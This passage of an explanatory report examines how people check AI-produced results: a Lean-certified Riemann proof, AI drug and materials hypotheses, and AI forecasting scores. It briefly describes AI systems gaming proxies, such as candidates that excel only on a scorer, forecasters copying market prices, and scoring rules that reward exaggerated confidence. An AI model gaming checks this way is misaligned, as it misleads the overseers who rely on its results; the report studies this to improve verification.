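The size of proof libraries may become a bigger problem than bugs. Some people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, and de Moura writes that the current way of using external kernels can't handle developments that large. Unless this changes, people overseeing the largest proofs may have to rely on fewer independent checks.

### Is certification enough without understanding?

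In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which lets people see why the theorem is true. Before AI separated the two, mathematicians got them together, because no one could construct an enormous logical proof without first grasping the main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a machine-checked proof gives an answer, but that a real solution must also be intelligible.

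*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* discusses the Riemann hypothesis and says that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony. In principle, a reader can go through the proof on their own and see that it works.

Others are content to have the certificate before the explanation. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and look forward to explanations of its ideas. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling those ideas to take years but considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available. Hales cares most about mathematics being consistent and reliable, which formal proof provides.

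The two sides hardly disagree about whether the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede write in *After Math* that a formal proof "secures certainty", and their complaint is about what else a proof should do. An overseer who only has to decide whether to accept the claim can therefore accept it, but one who wants to extend the method to another problem, or to judge which part of the argument is new, needs more than the certificate.

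Accepting the Riemann proof depends less on testimony than it seems to. Anyone with a fast enough machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can have con-leche check it in a few minutes. They have to trust the software and hardware, but they don't have to take Alpöge's or Sutherland's word for it. Very few people could check a long conventional proof in number theory, and everyone else would have to trust those specialists. Masullo wrote his draft for people to read, and even specialists couldn't quickly say whether it was right.

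Intelligible arguments can also mislead when nobody has checked the details. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge this, citing a 1990s criticism of the geometer William Thurston. He had announced a major theorem with great insight but incomplete proofs, and two mathematicians warned that such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Others can't safely build on the result, but they get little credit for filling in the gaps.

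The strongest argument for certifying first is that it makes explanation easier. Sernau and colleagues could cut more than 99% of the Riemann proof because Lean could check whether the shorter version still worked. People trying to understand the argument also know they aren't wasting their time on a false theorem. On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them. He put the Riemann proof last and expected digesting it to take some time, but noted that there was at least a human author to ask.

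Work on checking the proof has begun. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and locates the main difficulty in a single estimate about sums over primes. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of several AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality of this kind, but reduces the inequality to 13 further hypotheses that it doesn't yet prove.

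Mathematicians will have to check a finished guide by reading it. Bastounis and colleagues showed that a readable argument can differ from the Lean proof it is meant to explain, and the certificate covers only the Lean proof. Mathematicians checking the guide will, however, already know that the final theorem is true.

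## How are findings checked when only an experiment can settle them?

A proof can settle a question in mathematics, but to show that a drug works or that a powder is a new material, someone has to run a test and interpret the result. The test may be a program that scores answers, a second analysis of existing data or a physical experiment, and what passing it establishes depends on the kind of test.

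### Programs that score answers

The easiest of these tests to run is a scoring program. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a report on AI agents in science, describes how the company's AlphaEvolve system uses one. The user supplies a problem written as code and a way to score solutions. AI agents write many candidate programs, and the scorer runs them. The system then keeps the best ones and creates new versions from them, without anyone having to read the candidates along the way.

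An earlier Google DeepMind system, FunSearch, used a similar loop in 2023 on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. On the eight-dimensional grid, which has 6,561 points, the largest known set had 496 points. FunSearch wrote a program that produced a set of 512. Anyone can confirm this by having a computer generate the points and test all of the roughly 22 million groups of three. Passing this test shows that a set of 512 exists, but ruling out a set of 513 would take a proof.

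The FunSearch score is conclusive because the program tests the claim itself, whereas many scorers test only a stand-in. If a program times sorting algorithms on a thousand lists, the winner is fast on those lists but may be slow, or even wrong, on others. The more candidates a system tries, the more likely it is to find one that does well only on the test. In materials science, the score may come from a simulation, so Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve's top-scoring candidates there as "leads, not final results". A chemist still has to make a proposed catalyst, for example, and measure its performance.

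### Analysing the same data twice

Rerunning an analysis can catch a calculation error, and it also shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. The two analyses of Kosmos's heart data agreed closely. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the direction of the effect held up but its size did not. Robin is a system from FutureHouse, a research organisation, that proposes drugs and analyses the resulting laboratory data. Its analysis agent, Finch, found that one drug had increased a certain activity in cells 7.5-fold, while a human scientist analysing the same data found a 1.75-fold increase.

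The data came from a flow cytometer, a machine that measures the light given off by individual cells. An analyst has to decide which readings come from single living cells and which come from debris, clumps or dead cells, and the choice of cut-offs can change the result. Ghareeb and colleagues single out only one difference in method, which is that the human also subtracted background light. They describe the background as minimal, so subtracting it probably doesn't explain the gap. An overseer can reasonably conclude that the drug had an effect, but shouldn't rely on the figure of 7.5.

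Finch can also give different results when it analyses the same data twice with the same instructions, so Robin can run it ten times and look for a consensus. This averages out random variation, but ten runs of the same agent may all make the same mistake. The human's separate analysis is therefore a better check.

### Robin's drug for blindness

The drug was a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina swallows debris from the light-sensing cells, but does so less well in people with the disease. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed finding a drug that would make this layer swallow more debris. It then reviewed about 400 papers and suggested 30 existing drug candidates, which an AI judge ranked by comparing them in pairs.

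FutureHouse's researchers tested the top five. They gave each treatment to a standard laboratory line of retinal cells, waited an hour, and added beads that glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. Three hours later they compared the glow with that of cells given only the solvent. Y-27632, a compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased the glow. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

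This is good evidence that ripasudil made these cells take up more beads. The evidence that it works better than Y-27632 is weaker, because the researchers used it at five times the concentration, and Ghareeb and colleagues say a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure. The researchers also used beads, which were easier to get, instead of the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin suggested. Cells that take up more beads may not clear more of the debris that builds up in an eye. According to a May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), the work now includes validation in primary human retinal cells, which should be a more realistic test. Showing that the drug protects people's sight would require a clinical trial.

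Parts of the idea had already been published. Other researchers had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease, which involves abnormal blood vessels. When Ghareeb and colleagues traced the origin of Robin's idea, they found one paper in its search results showing that Y-27632 helped sluggish retinal cells from human donors swallow more. To their knowledge, nobody had proposed treating the dry form this way. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White of FutureHouse acknowledges that people online were calling the idea "obvious in retrospect". That is a fair criticism of its originality, but the earlier paper also makes the new result more believable because two laboratories have now seen a similar effect.

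In another well-known case, José Penadés's team at Imperial College London asked Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates and ranks hypotheses, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Two days later, its top hypothesis was that the pieces attach themselves to tails from a range of viruses. The team had already reached the same conclusion after years of experiments but had not published it. The team could therefore test Co-Scientist's answer against its own unpublished result, and the evidence for the claim comes from the team's experiments.

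Much of the answer was already public, though. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that the team had discovered these pieces of DNA by 2023 and that they build viral heads but lack tails. A 2023 paper by the team, which Co-Scientist had as input, described them taking tails from viruses. Co-Scientist still had to infer that the tails could come from a wider range of viruses than the team had assumed. That inference is useful, but it is a smaller step than solving a ten-year problem from scratch.

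### An effect without an explanation

Google also tested Co-Scientist's hypotheses on questions that had no known answer. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, asked it for drugs that nobody had tried against acute myeloid leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts chose three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked in several types of leukaemia cell. Co-Scientist had suggested KIRA6 because the drug blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins.

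The table shows the concentration needed to halve the cells' viability. A lower figure means the drug is more potent.

| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemia control | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

A useful drug should harm leukaemia cells at doses that spare other cells. KIRA6 did this clearly in KG-1a, where it was 18 times as potent as in the control cells. It was only slightly more potent in NOMO-1 than in the control cells, and much less potent in HL-60 and MOLM-13. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that blocking IRE1α may work best against more primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, such as KG-1a.

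The experiment confirms that KIRA6 harms these cells, but not that it does so by blocking IRE1α. Mahameed, Wilhelm and colleagues (2019) had already reported in *The unfolded protein response modulators GSK2606414 and KIRA6 are potent KIT inhibitors* that KIRA6 also strongly blocks KIT, a protein that drives growth in some leukaemias. The cells may have died because the drug blocked IRE1α, KIT or something else, and a viability test can't distinguish between these causes. One way to test Co-Scientist's explanation would be to delete the gene for IRE1α and add the drug again. If the drug were just as potent, the explanation would be wrong. The result would matter to doctors because the explanation suggests which patients to treat.

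Robin's work has a similar gap. The gene ABCA1, which helps pump fats out of cells, was three times as active as usual in cells treated with Y-27632. This increase might be part of how the drug works, or it might happen in any cell that has engulfed more material. Ghareeb and colleagues say further work is needed to tell whether the changes in gene activity are specific to the drug.

Even a strong effect in cells may not carry over to patients. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug that Co-Scientist also suggested for leukaemia, was potent at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. But in an earlier clinical trial, the drug on its own did little for heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had a RAS mutation. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment instead, which might work better. In a later analysis, however, the system identified frail, heavily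 treated patients as a promising group for the drug, although they closely resemble the patients it had done little for in the trial.

### What did the A-Lab make?

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023 its developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 new materials that computer models had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed powders, heated them and took X-ray measurements. Software then compared each X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target material to determine whether the robots had made it.

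Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton re-examined the X-ray data with colleagues. According to Griffin's (2025) summary in *Google's latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers*, they concluded that none of the materials was new. They argued that the software had often fitted the patterns badly and had missed disorder in the crystals.

Suppose the models predict a crystal in which atoms of two metals sit in alternating layers. If the metals instead mix at random across the same positions, the main X-ray peaks look almost the same, because the overall framework hasn't changed. The layered version should also have some extra peaks, but these are often faint. Software that considers only the layered version may therefore report a success when the powder is the mixed one. The critics concluded that about two thirds of the claimed successes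 were probably mixed versions that chemists already knew.

The A-Lab team replied that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully than its software had, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, since nobody disputed that they had mixed and heated the powders, but a poor one of the claim that the materials were new. The dispute was about what the measurements meant, and repeating them with the same software would probably have given the same wrong answer. The published record also helped settle the dispute, because the critics had to know which compounds other chemists had already made.

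A flawed measurement can also support a true claim. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, recall that in 1924 the astronomer Walter Adams claimed to have confirmed Einstein's prediction of an effect of gravity on light. His measurements and the theoretical assumptions behind them were both flawed. Critics used the episode against Einstein's theory for decades, until better experiments confirmed the effect.

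### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

AI systems can now propose hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them, because careful tests depend on equipment, staff and cells that take time to grow. Cornelio and colleagues call this the verification bottleneck. They point out that researchers in fields such as drug discovery often call a promising molecule a "discovery" before anyone has shown that it works. Google DeepMind describes AI agents as "conjecture machines", borrowing from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation.

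Fields differ in how much they can check without an experiment. Physicists can often test a hypothesis against well-established equations first. Biologists have fewer exact laws to rely on and do more of their checking by hand. In medicine, the best test is usually a randomised trial, which is slow and subject to ethical limits. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) note that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate, which is why they tested Co-Scientist on a question whose answer they already had.

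When there are too many hypotheses to test, laboratories need a quick way to choose among them. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000, of which 50 are true. A screen has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it passes 80% of the true ones, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it rejects 90% of the false ones. It passes 40 of the 50 true hypotheses and 95 of the 950 false ones, so the share of those passed that will hold up is

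40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

A laboratory that can run 20 full experiments would expect to find one true hypothesis by choosing at random from the original 1,000, and about six by choosing from those that passed the screen. However, the screen also rejects ten true hypotheses, and nobody knows which ones they are.

| Screen | True ones passed | False ones passed | Share that hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 95 | 30% |
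| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Two independent screens in a row | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Only 10 of the 1,000 are true | 8 | 99 | 7% |

False hypotheses greatly outnumber true ones, so a screen improves most by rejecting more of the false ones. If a system produces more ideas but a smaller share of them are true, the same screen becomes much less useful. Adding a second screen helps a lot, but only if the two make unrelated mistakes. Two language models that have read the same papers probably make many of the same mistakes.

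It is hard to know how good a real screen is. On average, about seven of the top ten drugs chosen by Robin's AI judge were also in the experts' top ten. When given the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. These figures measure agreement and consistency, not sensitivity or specificity. To estimate those, researchers would also have to test some of the low-ranked drugs. Any screen based on reading warrants caution, since Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of research ideas only weakly predicted how the projects turned out.

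The starting figure of 5% may be too pessimistic for some systems. Of the leukaemia drugs that experts picked from Co-Scientist's list, three of the first five worked in cells, as did one of the next three. In a test on liver scarring, two of Co-Scientist's three candidates worked, while neither of the two drugs picked by Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, did. But these samples are very small, experts had already removed the weaker suggestions, and success meant only an effect on cells in a laboratory.

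The liver drugs may also have been easier to guess than they seemed. A critic quoted in Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* said they were already well known to reduce scarring, but Google DeepMind (2026), in a separate account of Peltz's experiments, says only a handful of papers had linked one of the drugs to liver scarring. Either way, ideas with some earlier support are more likely to pass a test than completely new ones, so a system's success rate on them may overstate how well it would do on new ideas.

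Building more laboratories would relieve the shortage directly. Google DeepMind recommends public investment in automated laboratories and notes that the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of them. It also acknowledges that they are expensive and suit only some fields. The A-Lab dispute showed that they will also need reliable ways to interpret the results their robots produce.

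### Writing scientific claims in Lean

Checking a scientific claim partly involves reasoning, which a machine could take over. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) propose that AI agents write scientific arguments in Lean, a proof assistant. The agent lists its assumptions and proves that its conclusion follows from them. Lean checks the proof, and a human scientist approves or rejects the assumptions and confirms that the conclusion answers the original question.

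One of their test tasks was to predict when a cup of coffee at 90°C will cool to 60°C. A common model assumes that the rate of cooling is proportional to the difference between the coffee and the room. If the room is at 20°C and the constant of proportionality is *k* per minute, the time is

t = ln(70/40) / k ≈ 0.56 / k

With *k* = 0.03 the answer is about 19 minutes, and with *k* = 0.05 it is about 11. Lean would accept either calculation because each follows from its assumptions, but finding out which value is right for a particular cup requires a thermometer.

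The other tasks were predicting the colour of the next ball drawn from a box, estimating the number of fish in a lake, and choosing when to add salt to heating water. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached correct answers on all four tasks. The human reviewer had to read 16 to 97 lines, rather than the 115 to 428 lines of the full proofs, but sometimes had to look at several versions. In the fish task, the Claude agent needed 43 Lean checks and six human reviews. These were simple problems with familiar models, and the fish data came from a simulation, so it isn't clear how much reading the method would save on something like Robin's drug.

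Cornelio and colleagues had argued in 2025 that an approach based on Lean couldn't be applied broadly to science. Mathematicians share a set of axioms, but natural scientists don't, and even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity conflict. Translating a scientific problem into formal language can also introduce errors. Medvedev and colleagues partly get around the lack of shared axioms by choosing assumptions for each problem. They can't avoid the translation problem, so they ask the scientist to check the formal conclusion.

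Cornelio and colleagues describe a narrower approach that suits fields with established equations. Their system, AI-Descartes, looks for formulas that fit a dataset, then uses a theorem prover to measure how far each one departs from known theory. The system can rule out a formula that fits the data by chance but breaks a physical law. It can also compare rival theories against the data, which helps when the accepted theory may be wrong.

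Medvedev and colleagues argue that human researchers remain necessary because Lean can only deduce conclusions from what it is given. Scientists usually work from observations to a general theory, and no amount of data proves a theory without further assumptions, such as a probability model. They argue that a machine may propose these assumptions but a human has to confirm them, so future researchers will need sound knowledge of the world and fluency in Lean.

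The argument about deduction is convincing, but it shows only that Lean isn't enough. A second AI system might review the assumptions as well as a person could, but the study didn't test this. A human reviewer also can't always tell whether an assumption is true by reading it. A Lean version of the Robin result would need the assumption that cells swallow beads much as they swallow debris in the eye. A biologist could recognise this assumption as the weak point, but would need another experiment to find out whether it is true.

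A short list of assumptions would still have helped in the A-Lab dispute, because a chemist could have objected before publication to the assumption that every element has its own position in the crystal. Medvedev and colleagues also suggest databases of assumptions certified by experts, which would leave each reviewer with less to read. A mistaken entry would affect every argument that relied on it, so the experts would need to record which experiments support each assumption and under what conditions.

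## How can a prediction be checked before the event?

An overseer often has to act before the event shows whether a prediction was right, and no document can settle the question early. Even an official announcement that an election will take place in May is only good evidence, because the government could still postpone the vote.

### What sources can supply

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give a typical forecasting question from September 2025: would the swimmer Summer McIntosh still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later? A search can show how often that record has changed hands, which gives a base rate. It can also show whether any major races are scheduled before the deadline and what other forecasters or betting markets expect.

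An overseer can check the facts that a forecast assumes like any other recorded facts. If a model assumes that there are no big races in a given month and one is scheduled, its forecast needs revising. But two forecasters who agree on all the facts may still give probabilities of 90% and 97%, and no source can show which of them is right.

AI systems are good at collecting this material. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes an agent from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with. The agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour, so it can use detailed base rates where a person would rely on judgement. Its forecasts should also be easier to check, since more of the reasoning rests on facts that someone can look up.

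### Scoring probabilities

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable, and it takes many forecasts to tell. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast the chance of rain on each of 20 days, ten of which turn out wet.

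| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% every day | 0.25 |
| Ben | 90% on ten days, nine of them wet, and 10% on the other ten, one of them wet | 0.09 |
| Cal | 100% where Ben said 90%, and 0% where Ben said 10% | 0.10 |

Ann and Ben are both calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Ben is off by 0.1 on 18 days and by 0.9 on two, so his score is (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.09. Cal favors the correct outcome as often as Ben but scores slightly worse because he was certain on the two days he got wrong.

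The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to misreport what they believe. If someone believes an event has probability *p* but reports *f*, their expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) that scoring the plain distance from the outcome instead encourages people to say 0% or 100%. The same forecaster would then expect an error of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A developer who trained a model on that measure would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

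A scored record can also reveal systematic errors that are easy to correct. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that language models hedge, for example by saying 60% when the right figure is about 85%. By the formula above, that adds 0.0625 to the expected score. A simple statistical adjustment that pushes forecasts away from 50% removes much of the problem. Hedging may matter less in newer systems. Cassi, a company whose system has been among the best AI forecasters, told Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds that current models were already broadly well calibrated (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*).

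### ForecastBench

The best-known record of this kind is ForecastBench, a running test from the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with the general public and with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is designed to contain only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted, so a model can't have memorised them.

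Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software uses databases to generate half of them, such as whether there will be more riots than usual in the Philippines in a given month. The other half, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and today's models answer different ones, so the Institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. After this adjustment, a forecaster who scores 0.18 where the market scored 0.20 does better than one who scores 0.03 where the market scored 0.01. For database questions, it uses a statistical model to estimate difficulty from the performance of all the forecasters. *Agentic Forecasting with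 Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores in tests of a forecasting system.

Since March 2026 the Institute has reported a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. The October 2025 figures in the table are converted from the Brier scores that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger gave, which were 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5.

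| Date of report | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 71.5 | 68.2 | 3.3 |
| March 2026 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 2.7 |
| October 2026 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 0.1 |

The October 2026 figures come from Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). He notes that a forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would also score 68.9, which is much better than guessing but far from perfect. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

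Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts, but they later withdrew the claim. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome, so it encourages forecasters to exaggerate their confidence.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, including ones from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions. In October 2025, a straight-line projection had put parity in November 2026, and by March 2026 a similar projection had moved it to May 2027, so both dates were too late.

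"Parity" here means that the test did not detect a difference. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would be quite likely even if the two were equally accurate. But the data are compatible with a modest gap in either direction. The Institute acknowledges this and adds that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

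### Is the comparison with humans fair?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the human baseline. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is serious. The superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their answers, although research has shown they do better in teams. The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in October that the Institute was still gathering human forecasts, and no results seem to have come out since.

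Another tournament, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, already has up-to-date human forecasts. Metaculus gives the same questions to AI bots and to ten professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. A score below zero means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
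|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Bots also came close to strong human forecasters on these fresh questions, so the old baseline probably isn't the main reason for the result on ForecastBench.

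Another complaint is about the choice of questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that the database questions favour systems that can process a lot of data quickly, and that developers now know which databases to prepare for. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. An overseer who wants to know next month's temperature need not care whether the forecaster succeeded through insight or by processing more data. But good results on such questions are weaker evidence that the forecaster can predict a coup or a new technology, for which there may be little data.

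Models can also copy other people's forecasts. Entrants in ForecastBench's main competition see the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, measured how much seeing the price helps. The Institute's test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

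Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests. That correction also addresses the concern raised in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that, with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the humans by chance. The two that came closest to beating the price were Cassi's system, with 76.6, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, with 75.6. Both scores are well above 70.9, so copying alone can't explain them, but most of their advantage over a coin toss was already in the price.

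Murphy found something similar with a baseline that used no language model. It gave the market price for market questions and a historical base rate for database questions, and scored 69.9. Murphy's system scored 73.3 and was the only one of four AI systems to do significantly better overall than this baseline. A good forecaster should use the market price when there is one. But a new prediction from an AI system usually has no market, and the scores of 51.5 suggest that a model may do much worse on its own.

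Alur and colleagues have better evidence of independent skill. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, their system did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone. The combination could not have done better if the system had only copied the market's forecasts.

### Leakage in backtests

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls live scoring the ideal method but notes that waiting for the events can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. This works only if nothing reveals the outcome to the model, and the model's training data may already include it. Researchers can reduce that risk by choosing events from after the training data ends.

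Searches are harder to control. Suppose a model in a backtest must predict, as of October, whether a candidate will win an election in November. The search tool may return an October profile of the candidate to which the publisher later added a link headed "The new president's first 100 days". That link reveals the result. Glockner and colleagues found the same problem in fact-checking datasets whose evidence includes the fact-check itself.

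Murphy used four safeguards against leaks of later information. The search engine filtered pages by date, a language model checked the results for leaks, the data tools returned nothing from after the forecast date, and the software blocked sites that would reveal the answer. A second model still flagged later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results. If leaks occur independently, a forecaster that reads 20 results has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.985²⁰) of seeing at least one. The share of spoiled forecasts should be lower, because many leaks would be harmless and they probably cluster on a few questions.

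Alur and colleagues call the problem "foreknowledge bias". They also tested their system on markets that were still open, where no page could contain the outcome, and it was again competitive with the market, although the sample was modest. An overseer can reasonably use a backtest to compare versions of a system, but a live record is much better evidence of how well it forecasts.

### Checking forecasts against each other

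Some forecasts can't be scored for decades. An overseer can still test whether a system's forecasts are consistent with each other, because probabilities have to obey certain rules whatever happens. For example, the probabilities of an event and of its negation must sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a treaty will be in force in 2040 and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. These add up to 120%. If the model bets at its own odds, it should pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the treaty is in force and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it isn't. The pair costs £1.20 and exactly one ticket pays out, so the model loses 20p either way. If the two probabilities added up to 80%, someone could buy both tickets from the model for 80p and collect £1.

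The Brier score penalises the same mistake. Lowering each forecast by 10 points gives 60% and 40%, which sum to 1.

| Sum of the two squared errors | Treaty in force | Treaty not in force |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The corrected pair scores better in both cases, so the overseer can tell in 2026 that the original pair was a mistake.

Many other checks of this kind are possible. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, and two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. The overseer can also ask the same question several times. When Murphy ran the same agent five times on one question, its forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points because different searches had turned up different evidence. An overseer who had seen only one of those forecasts might have trusted it far too much.

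Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A model can pass the first check without any information about the events by giving every event and its negation 50%. Software can also make the treaty forecasts consistent by rescaling them to 58% and 42%, but this adds no information about treaties.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models forecast the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares their median forecasts with an expert panel's.

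| Event | Models, by 2050 | Models, by 2100 | Experts, by 2050 | Experts, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 6% | 12.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 8.5% | 19% | 4.2% | 10% |

Both sets of estimates are consistent, since the chances rise with time and a catastrophe from any cause is always rated more likely than one caused by AI. Yet the models' figure for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is three times the experts'. The questions were worded slightly differently, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The models' individual answers for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. Checking for consistency can't show which of these figures is closest to the truth.

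### Forecasts that scoring hardly reaches

Scores are little help in judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 2% chance and another gives each 6%. If 2% is right, the first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.0016 per event, and it would take about 200 events to separate the two with reasonable confidence. A forecast for 2050 can be scored against only one set of outcomes, and people need the forecast long before those outcomes are known.

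When a prediction can't yet be checked, the forecaster's record on nearer questions is a possible substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored superforecasters and subject experts who had forecast long-term dangers in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records give little reason to prefer one group's forecasts for the end of the century.

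Even a good forecasting record may not carry over to an unusual subject. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. A single surprise proves little, because one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most. Repeated errors in the same direction are much harder to explain as bad luck. The problem of how far success on scored questions can justify trust in unscored ones also arises outside forecasting.

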